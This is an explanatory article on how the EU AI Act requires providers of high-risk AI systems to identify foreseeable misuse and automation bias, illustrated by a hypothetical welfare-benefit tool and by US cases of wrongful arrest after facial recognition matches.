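# Identifying foreseeable misuse and automation bias in high-risk AI systems

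## What the law asks of providers, and the terms it uses

The European Union is making it a legal duty for developers of high-risk artificial intelligence systems to try to predict, before release, how people will misuse a system and where they will trust its output too much. The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers of the systems it classes as high-risk to, among other things, manage the risks of foreseeable misuse and design the systems so that people can oversee them properly. These requirements start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act mostly sets goals and leaves much of the method to European technical standards, which are late.

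### The benefit tool

A hypothetical system helps a public authority decide who gets a welfare benefit. The authority receives 10,000 applications a year. The system scores each one and recommends refusing 2,000, but 200 of those recommendations are wrong because the applicant is entitled to the benefit. A caseworker decides each application, and the system has no power to refuse anyone.

A manager at the authority notices the scores in a database and starts using them to rank caseworkers. Those who often grant applications that the tool scored badly rank lowest. Nobody built or tested the tool for judging staff, and a low-ranked caseworker may have caught more of the 200 errors than their colleagues.

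Meanwhile, one of the caseworkers has stopped opening the files and approves every refusal the tool recommends. Because 1,800 of the tool's 2,000 recommendations are right, there may be little sign of trouble until a refused applicant appeals.

The manager's ranking can make the unread approvals more common, because a caseworker who knows that disagreeing with the tool looks bad has a good reason to stop disagreeing. A developer that studied the two problems as unrelated could easily miss this.

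### Who is responsible, and for which systems

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The company that sells the benefit tool is a provider. The authority is a deployer, which is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If the authority had commissioned the tool from a contractor and run it under its own name, it would have been both, and would have had the provider's duties too.

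Most of those duties apply only to high-risk systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can fall into that category. The first covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys, where the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers AI used in any of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

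The benefit tool is high-risk under Annex III. Point 5(a) of *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The tool is still high-risk if a caseworker takes the final decision. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of worked examples, gives the example of a high-risk system that analyses claims for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The manager's ranking falls under a different entry in the annex, point 4(b), which covers monitoring and evaluating workers, so the manager has put the tool to a second high-risk use that nobody assessed.

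Article 6(3) excludes some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. One of the European Commission's examples is software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who grants or denies healthcare benefits. It qualifies partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exception therefore depends on behaviour that over-reliance erodes, since a case handler who reads only the summary has not reviewed the reports. The benefit tool could not use this exception, because it evaluates eligibility itself. It also very likely profiles applicants, and an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out. The IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from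 Malta's data protection authority, describes guidance with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. That guidance is a draft, so the line between the categories may still shift a little.

### Misuse and automation bias

Intended purpose means the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, technical documentation, sales material and promotional statements. A provider can therefore widen the intended purpose without meaning to. If it advertises the benefit tool in a brochure as giving "insight into team performance", then ranking caseworkers is arguably part of the intended purpose, and the provider should have assessed it as such.

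Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition does not require bad intent, so the manager's ranking can be misuse even if the manager sincerely believes it is fair. It also does not require a person to choose the misuse. If the authority's personnel software automatically imported the scores and built the ranking, that would fit the definition too.

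Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output of an automated system. Article 3, which lists definitions, does not include the term, but Article 14, on human oversight, explains it briefly. The bias leads to over-reliance, which means accepting output that is wrong, as when the caseworker approves one of the 200 mistaken refusals. The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting output that is right. A caseworker would make that error by distrusting the tool and granting the benefit to people who did not qualify. The caseworker is also the overseer, the person assigned to watch the system and intervene.

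Whether a caseworker who approves refusals without reading the file is misusing the tool depends on the provider's instructions. The caseworker is using the tool for benefit decisions, as intended, but the intended purpose also includes the conditions of use. If the instructions require the caseworker to read the file before deciding, skipping it is a very foreseeable departure from the intended purpose. If the instructions don't mention this, the same conduct looks like intended use by an overseer with automation bias. The distinction should matter little to the provider, because the applicant loses the same money either way and the Act's risk management duties cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

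### From hazard to residual risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It also uses "hazard" and "residual risk" without defining them. Both terms come from product safety, where a hazard is a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people are exposed to the hazard. Harm is the resulting injury or, under this Act, interference with someone's fundamental rights.

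| | Approving refusals unread | Ranking caseworkers by score |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A recommendation to refuse someone who is entitled to the benefit | Scores that look like a measure of staff performance |
| Hazardous situation | The recommendation reaches a caseworker who does not open the file | The manager compares caseworkers by how often they depart from the scores |
| Harm | The applicant loses the benefit and cannot pay the rent | A careful caseworker loses a promotion |

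The middle row accounts for human behaviour. The tool produces 200 wrong refusal recommendations a year, but the number of applicants who lose money because of them could be anywhere from none to 200, depending on what caseworkers do. A provider that reported only the tool's error rate would describe the hazard but leave out most of what determines the harm.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures have taken effect. Suppose the provider changes the screen so that a caseworker must open the file before confirming a refusal. Some wrong refusals will still get through, since people can open a file without reading it. The provider then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or requires further measures.

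### Five articles and how they connect

The duties that matter most for misuse and automation bias are in five articles of the Act, all of which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk.

- *Article 9* requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of the AI system and deals with both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must leave an acceptable residual risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole.
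- *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Among other things, overseers must be in a position to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the output.
- *Article 13* requires instructions for use. They must describe the oversight measures and any foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
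- *Article 26* is addressed to deployers, which must follow the instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents.
- *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, some of which deployers may supply.

The manager's ranking shows how these provisions fit together. Under Article 9, the provider lists the ranking as a foreseeable misuse and decides to keep individual scores out of the reports that managers can download. Some managers will still get the scores another way, so the provider uses the instructions required by Article 13 to warn against judging staff by them. Under Article 26, the authority must take measures to ensure that its staff follow those instructions. If a manager ranks staff anyway and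 a caseworker complains, the authority should pick this up through its monitoring and inform the provider. The provider then uses its own monitoring under Article 72 to inform its risk management under Article 9. The reason given in *Recital 155*, part of the Act's preamble, is that providers should be able to learn from experience of use and correct problems in time.

The safeguards are weakest where the provider's control ends. A provider can design a screen and write a warning, but it does not set the caseworker's daily quota, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the lawyers Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the consequences of writing a psychological concept into a statute. They call the division of responsibility between provider and deployer asymmetric and doubt that authorities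 can easily enforce a duty to enable awareness. Their sharper criticism is that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The point about context seems right for the benefit tool, at least, because the quota and the ranking may matter more than anything on the screen.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Accounts that give different adoption dates may be referring to different steps.

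The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the benefit tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Guidance from before the amendment gives the old dates.

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet, so the article seems to have no practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. If it publishes them on the deadline, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use them.

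Older systems get more time. If the provider releases the benefit tool before 2 December 2027 and makes no significant change to its design afterwards, the high-risk rules do not apply to it until 2 August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A bank's credit-scoring system in the same position would have no final deadline. Awkwardly, a provider that redesigns an old system to reduce over-reliance might have to meet the full set of duties sooner, if the redesign counts as significant.

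### What the amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council left Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged but softened Article 4, which covers AI literacy (the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly). Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The change matters less for the benefit tool because the separate duty in Article 26 to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training still stands.

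The amendment treats machinery and medical devices differently. It moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so Articles 9, 13, 14, 26 and 72 no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay in Section A, where the Act applies directly alongside the sectoral law. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular duties for Section A products if the sectoral law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could reduce a device maker's risk management and oversight duties but not a hospital's duties under Article 26. The Commission has to specify the limits by 2 August 2027.

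The amendment also made reasonably foreseeable misuse part of a prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards, which must take foreseeable misuse into account. The preamble counts foreseeable circumvention of the safeguards as such misuse, provided it takes no significant technical modification. This rule concerns banned practices and does not bind anyone interpreting Article 9, but it suggests that lawmakers think providers can be expected to foresee deliberate evasion as well as honest mistakes.

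### Comparable laws elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is probably the closest equivalent. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI to manage risks, protect users and provide for human supervision. In the United States, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, would require developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about reasonably foreseeable uses and about known harmful or inappropriate ones. The legislature later postponed the start from February to June 2026, while pressure to rewrite the law continued. Providers selling in Colorado are safer working from the current statute, since the 2024 text may no longer match what the state requires.

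## Setting up risk management from a standard

Article 9 requires a risk management system but leaves most of the procedure to the provider. Few providers will invent their own, so they usually start by choosing a published standard to build on. They can easily choose the wrong one, because some risk management standards address harm to the people a product could hurt, while others address risks to the organisation itself.

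ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, contains a note about confusion over the meaning of "risk". ISO 31000, the general standard on which it builds, defines risk as any deviation from an organisation's objectives, including a welcome one, whereas safety standards count only potential harm. If the provider of the benefit tool used the ISO 31000 meaning, it could record the 200 wrong recommendations as a threat to its reputation, buy liability insurance and mark the risk as treated. The insurance would cover the provider's legal costs but would not help the refused applicants.

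### Whom each standard protects

Providers are likely to come across six documents. ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, and "prEN" marks a draft European standard. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.

| Document | What it manages | Misuse and human factors |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Harm from a medical device | Manufacturers must document reasonably foreseeable misuse; a companion standard, IEC 62366-1, deals with use errors |
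| prEN 18228 | Risks from an AI system to health, safety and fundamental rights | One clause on reasonably foreseeable misuse; human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3 |
| ISO 31000 | Effects of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives | Human behaviour and culture as a general principle |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The same, for organisations that make or use AI | The level of automation as a source of risk |
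| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's policies and procedures for AI | An impact assessment that includes foreseeable misuse |
| NIST framework | Risks to people, organisations and ecosystems | Operator proficiency, human oversight and human-AI interaction |

prEN 18228 is a close relative of ISO 14971. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated for comment in May 2026. It builds on "product-safety-focused risk management" and takes its definition of a risk management file from the European edition of the medical standard. The draft uses the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and adds two notes: the behaviour in question includes that of all types of relevant users, and misuse can be intentional or unintentional. ISO 14971 has very similar notes. The scope of the draft expressly excludes "managing risk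 faced by organizations".

The maker of an AI medical device probably follows ISO 14971 already, and Article 9(10) of the AI Act allows it to combine the Act's risk management with procedures that other EU laws require. It would still have to add risks to fundamental rights, because ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A triage system that makes patients of one ethnic group wait longer, without injuring any of them, causes no harm under that definition but may well interfere with a fundamental right.

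ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain guidance but no requirements, so a provider has nothing in them to comply with. The authority that buys the benefit tool could sensibly use them for a different job, such as planning for lawsuits, strikes or a failed supplier.

The NIST framework addresses people who work with AI more directly than the other organisational documents do. It groups its recommended outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and Map includes processes for operator proficiency and human oversight. A provider could turn these into questions for its own risk analysis. But the framework has no legal standing under the Act, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

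### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means an outside auditor has checked that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, and corrects its failings.

But the certificate covers the organisation, whereas Article 9 applies to a particular system. The auditor does not have to decide whether the benefit tool's residual risk is acceptable, either for each hazard or overall. A company can have a well-run procedure for assessing its systems and still apply it badly to this one. It may also weigh harm to applicants against its own commercial objectives, which Article 9 does not authorise. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the EU's Official Journal, so the certificate has no special legal effect.

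According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), European standards writers chose not to work with ISO and IEC to close this gap for two key standards, including the one on risk.

A certified provider can probably reuse its document control, staff training records and internal audits, though. EN 18286 is the new European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a shop page with extracts from the October 2025 draft, lists an annex that matches the standard's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The provider will still need a separate risk file for the benefit tool.

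### The prEN 18228 process, step by step

A free preview of prEN 18228 includes the table of contents, introduction, scope and many of the definitions. These give the order of the work and the names of several records. The detailed requirements are in the paid text.

**Policy and acceptability criteria.** The process starts with management responsibilities, which include a policy for establishing the risk acceptability criteria. These criteria determine how much risk the provider will tolerate. The standard requires them to be objective but does not specify acceptable levels, so two providers could both follow it and tolerate different numbers of wrongly refused applicants. Setting the criteria early is sensible because a provider that already knows how many wrong refusals get past caseworkers will be tempted to call that number acceptable.

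The risk management plan and the risk management file come next. In ISO 14971, the plan assigns responsibilities and schedules reviews, among other things. prEN 18228 defines the file broadly as the set of records and other documents that risk management produces.

Risk analysis begins with the intended purpose, then covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, the system's risk-related characteristics, and finally hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations. The draft's misuse clause is no more than a page long, compared with about four pages for the acceptability criteria, so a provider should expect to bring its own method for finding misuse. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each harm.

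In the evaluation step, the provider compares the estimates with its criteria. Testing comes next, before risk control, because its first stated purpose in Article 9(6) is to identify the most appropriate measures. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Under the draft's definitions, the written test plan belongs in the risk file, and tests in real-world conditions can include a usability study. For the benefit tool, the provider could watch caseworkers use it in their own office with their normal workload.

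Like Article 9(5), the draft has a "hierarchy of risk control". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could have changed the design instead. After implementing and verifying its measures, the provider evaluates the residual risk and checks that its risk control is complete.

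**Overall residual risk and review.** A separate clause covers the residual risk of the system as a whole, which matters because risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. The manager's ranking encourages unread approvals, so treating the two as independent will underestimate the overall risk. A risk management review follows. In ISO 14971, the equivalent review takes place before the product goes on sale.

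**Pre-market and post-market activities.** The last clause covers collecting information, reviewing it and taking action. The process is iterative, so the provider can return to the analysis based on the results.

None of the headings mentions automation bias or human oversight. The draft instead incorporates requirements from prEN 18229-1, which it lists as "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but that reference looks out of date. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists prEN 18229 in three parts, with logging in part 1, transparency in part 2 and human oversight in part 3. A provider concerned about over-reliance will need part 3 as well as prEN 18228.

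The table shows one workable way for the provider of the benefit tool to divide up the records. The job titles are only illustrative.

| Step | Record in the risk file | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and criteria | Signed policy; limits for wrongly refused benefits and for harm to caseworkers | Top management, with legal advice on fundamental rights |
| Plan | Tasks, deadlines and responsible people | Risk manager |
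| Analysis | Intended purpose, list of misuses (including the manager's ranking), list of hazards | Product team, with a former caseworker |
| Estimation | Probability and severity of each harm, with the supporting evidence | Data analyst and human factors specialist |
| Evaluation | Comparison of each estimate with the criteria | Risk manager |
| Testing | Test plan and test completion report | Test lead |
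| Control | Measures, proof that they work, remaining risk | Designers; a colleague outside the design team verifies |
| Overall residual risk | Reasoned judgement on the tool as a whole | Risk manager; top management signs |
| Review | Confirmation that the team carried out the plan | A senior person from outside the project |
| Post-market activities | Complaints, deployer reports and resulting actions | Support team, using data from the authority |

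The authority doesn't write any of these, but the provider depends on it for much of the last row. The former caseworker may be the most valuable person listed in the table, because people who have worked to a daily quota know which steps their colleagues skip.

### Presumption of conformity and the late standards

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. In its reply to a complaint about AI standards, the Commission explains that it reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat it as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must demonstrate for itself that it meets all of those requirements.

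The presumption covers only the requirements that the cited standard covers. EN 18286 is the only such standard so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission's citation appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17 in particular. A provider that follows it fully must still show by other means that the benefit tool meets Article 9.

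The rest of the standards are late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. It revised the request in June 2025. The European Parliament timeline gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which is more plausible for a request issued in June 2025. If the later date is correct, only EN 18286 met the deadline, and only just. The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

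In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on an exceptional way to publish standards sooner. Under the terms in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can publish a draft without a formal vote if it does well in the public enquiry, and they hold over any comments for the next version. This saves months, but a first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

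As of December 2026, prEN 18228 and the three parts of prEN 18229 are still drafts. The German public enquiry on prEN 18228 ran from 11 September to 11 November. EN 18286 took about a year to get from enquiry draft to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be cited between May 2027, counting from the date on the draft, and September 2027, counting from the start of the German enquiry. Providers of Annex III systems would have about three to seven months before their duties begin on 2 December 2027. A dispute over the text could easily delay citation past that date.

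If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The dispute over paid and closed standards

DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft from 173.40 euros (catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Most providers of high-risk systems can afford that, although they will need several standards. The stronger objection to charging is that others, such as a refused applicant or a charity helping them, would have to pay to find out how the provider should have assessed the risk of a wrong refusal.

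Critics argue that the public should not have to buy rules with legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice partly supported them in March 2024, when it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards and overturned the Commission's refusal to release some to two non-profit organisations (Euronews, 2024). The ruling concerned access to documents held by the Commission and did not abolish the standards bodies' copyright. The court's reasoning probably extends to EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited that standard, but a draft such as prEN 18228 does not yet have the same legal status.

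Standards bodies reply that sales help to pay for the work and keep it independent of governments and large sponsors. A lot of money is at stake beyond AI. *When the technical meets the political*, johansen.se's commentary on the ruling, cites a Commission estimate of more than 3,600 harmonised standards over 30 years. CEN-CENELEC also defend the process as open, because all national members and stakeholders can take part in the enquiry. Somebody does have to pay for standards, but it doesn't follow that readers should. The Commission seems a more obvious candidate, since it requests these standards.

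Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wants the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission replied that it monitors the process closely, with seven officials registered as observers on the committee, but that drafting is a private activity led by the standards bodies. Its staff had earlier told the group that they held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Ombudsman was not fully satisfied and asked the Commission for more transparency, as announced on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

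### What a provider can use in the meantime

A provider can't wait for the final version of prEN 18228 if it wants to be ready by December 2027, because testing with real caseworkers could by itself take months. The provider can use the draft but can't claim a presumption of conformity from it. According to the cover page, the text may change without notice and nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

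AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, may have published the most detailed free guides of any regulator. Its guide on risk management, AESIA (2025), came out of a Spanish pilot project with companies and is not legally binding. It lists prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 23894 as the future basis for risk management and includes a spreadsheet with two worked use cases. In one example from the guide, a system recommends employees for promotion. The risk of leaking employees' personal data scores 3 for probability and 4 for impact, giving 12 out of a possible 15. The company's limit is 4, so it adds access controls until the score falls to 4.

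The method is easy to follow, but parts of it come from methods for managing an organisation's own risks. The guide calls the limit a "risk appetite" and lists insurance among the possible responses to risk, though it describes risk transfer as inherently for the organisation's own benefit. More seriously, it allows organisations to choose measures in proportion to their cost and their impact on the organisation. Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, without mentioning cost. Where the two differ, a provider should follow the Act. The guide's December 2025 edition also predates the 2026 amendment.

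For the benefit tool, the provider could reasonably organise the risk file under the prEN 18228 headings, borrow working methods from ISO 14971 and AESIA, and label each record with the paragraph of Article 9 it supports. If the final standard moves or renames a step, the provider can relabel its records without redoing the analysis.

The provider should be more careful with AESIA's procedure for identifying risks, which starts from the system's components and looks for threats to each one. This works well for corrupted training data but could easily miss the manager's ranking, where every component works as designed and the problem comes from someone using the scores in a new way. The guide's example treats a person, the data owner, as a component, so the provider could also add caseworkers and managers. It would still need a method for working out what they might do.

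## Listing the ways a system will be misused

A provider has to list the foreseeable misuses of its system before it can judge how likely or how harmful they are. The guide it is most likely to use, prEN 18228, has only a short clause on the subject. The Act's wording is also incomplete, so a provider that read Article 9 too literally could conclude that it doesn't need a list.

### A gap in Article 9

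Article 9(2) sets out four steps. Point (a) requires the provider to identify and analyse the risks of using the system for its intended purpose. Misuse first appears in point (b), which requires the provider to estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Point (c) adds risks found through monitoring after release. Point (d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a).

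The provider of the benefit tool must estimate the risk that a manager will rank caseworkers by score. That duty must include identifying the risk beforehand and acting on it afterwards, even though a literal reading requires neither. Nobody can estimate a risk they haven't identified, and the estimate would be pointless if it never led to a measure.

Other parts of the Act support a wider reading. Article 9(5)(a), in the consolidated text from the European Commission, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include risks from misuse. Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise the risks of foreseeable misuse. The clearest statement is in the preamble, where *Recital 65*, on the European Commission's site, calls for the provider to identify risks and implement measures in light of both the intended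 purpose and foreseeable misuse. A recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording.

Commentators tend to fill the gap without mentioning it. The guide from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, matches points (a) and (b) to the same two chapters, one of which covers identifying risks. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, treat the measures in point (d) as a response to the risks assessed under all three earlier points. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which contains compliance questions for hiring software, tells providers to list the misuse scenarios they have identified under point (b). The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC puts its misuse clause under the heading "Risk identification". None of this binds a court, but listing misuses takes little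 effort, and a provider would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

### How far foreseeability reaches

Recital 65 describes foreseeable misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of a particular AI system. "Readily" suggests that the provider can leave out behaviour that is merely conceivable. Because the recital refers to a particular system, a generic list is not enough. People's behaviour depends on what the system shows them and what they need from it.

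Article 9(3) limits the provider's duties to risks that it can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. This excludes fewer risks than it seems to, since a provider can warn about almost anything. For example, the provider of the benefit tool can't change the caseworkers' daily quota, but it can tell the authority how many files a caseworker can properly read in a day.

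*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) interprets the provider's responsibility as covering reasonably foreseeable applications but not arbitrary uses by deployers. For example, if an authority used the benefit tool to process fishing licence applications, the provider could fairly say it had no reason to expect this.

The provider needs to foresee the type of event, but not its exact course. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses an American case in which a burning rat started a fire. The defence argued that nobody could have foreseen a flaming rat, but this did not reduce liability because the risk of fire was foreseeable. American tort cases don't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, but the same approach suits a list of misuses. The entry "Someone uses the scores to judge staff" is specific enough, and the provider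 doesn't have to predict that they will do it by ranking staff.

Lawyers disagree about how hard a provider has to look for possible misuses. Some read "reasonably" in economic terms, so a provider can stop when further searching would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. Others would tie the effort to the severity of the possible harm. The second view seems closer to the purpose of the Act, since the first lets a provider weigh other people's rights against its own costs. Under either view, it is hard to call a misuse unforeseeable if it has already appeared in the news or in a public database.

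Because prEN 18228 also counts intentional misuse, the list should include people who knowingly break the rules, such as a caseworker who writes a script to click "confirm". Outsiders can misuse a system too. Article 15(5) separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the vulnerabilities listed in that article fit AI agents poorly, since agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and that the duty to assess foreseeable misuse partly makes up for this. A provider should therefore list deliberate manipulation even if its security team handles it.

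Under Recital 65, providers should also not have to give the system "specific additional training" to address foreseeable misuse, although the recital encourages them to consider it. "Training" here appears to mean retraining the model, not teaching the staff who use it. If managers misuse the scores, the provider of the benefit tool may not have to retrain its model, but it still has to consider hiding the scores.

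### Where over-reliance belongs

Over-reliance doesn't fit neatly on a list of misuses, because a doctor or caseworker can rely too much on an AI system while following every instruction. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* nevertheless treats it as misuse, giving the example of a busy doctor who relies too much on a system's suggestions.

Suppose two caseworkers each approve one of the benefit tool's wrong refusals. The first never opened the file, although the instructions required her to read it, so she misused the tool. The second used it as intended. She read every page, noticed a payslip that didn't fit the recommendation and assumed the tool must have taken it into account.

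The provider should therefore list over-reliance both as a hazard of normal use and as a misuse. If it appears only as a misuse, the provider will be tempted to write "always read the file" in the manual and blame the caseworker for every later error. The provider may not think about how people get around a required step if over-reliance is listed only under normal use. The two entries also need different evidence, because the provider can tell from a log that a caseworker never opened a file, but not that she read it and deferred to the tool anyway.

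*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check for omissions of this kind. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and lists the sources of risk behind them, including misuse and automation bias. The list is useful for checking a finished analysis, though it doesn't show what a particular manager might do with a score.

### Facial recognition leads that became arrests

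American police have misused facial recognition in much the same way for years, despite written warnings. An officer submits a photo of an unknown suspect, and the software searches a database for similar faces. Most or all of the faces it returns belong to people other than the suspect. The result is a lead, which detectives should check through ordinary investigation before arresting anyone.

Police forces knew that officers might treat a lead as an identification. Garvie (2023) quotes the report that Michigan State Police attach to search results, which states at the top, in capital letters, "This document is not a positive identification." Detroit's police department put a similar warning in its September 2019 policy, according to a page by the ACLU of Minnesota, which also quotes the International Association of Chiefs of Police calling a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more".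 Miami's assistant police chief told Congress that his department treated matches "like an anonymous tip", according to the digital rights group EFF. The same department wrongfully arrested Jason Vernau after a false match.

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler count 14 people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 after police relied on incorrect facial recognition results. Both work for the ACLU, which campaigns against police use of the technology and has represented some of those arrested. They describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, in the most detail.

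In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security camera image to a national email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the image through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photo. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that the impersonator had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case.

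Williams had never been to Maryland. Social media posts tagged with her location would have supported her alibi, but the detectives didn't check where she had been. They also didn't investigate a name on a fraudulent check that had no connection to the accounts. They compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike. Security staff at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants during an identity check on 23 June 2021 and detained her. She spent six months in jail and lost her job before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

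The warning on a lead is of little use if people forward the lead without it. By the time the second and third counties heard about Williams, a software match from an unknown source had become a recognised suspect. A provider could have predicted this by asking who might forward a result and what the recipient would see.

Other cases followed a similar pattern. A Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests, summarised in Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), found that police hadn't checked alibis in six and had failed to collect key evidence in five. Some officers described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams four months after the department adopted its warning. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Yu and Wessler list her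 pregnancy among the visible differences from the suspect that police overlooked.

Even when officers looked for confirmation, what they got was often worthless. Some put the person the software had found into a photo line-up with people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness picked the lookalike. This contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the photos, made after seeing the match. The two-person check that the AI Act requires for some biometric identification could fail in the same way.

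Nobody knows how common such arrests are. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896*, which records the Washington Post's findings as alleged misuse, covers at least eight people in a single entry. According to the database, Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, and fewer than 7% of defendants were told about the technology. People who never learn of a false match can't complain about it, so there are probably more cases than the 14 known ones.

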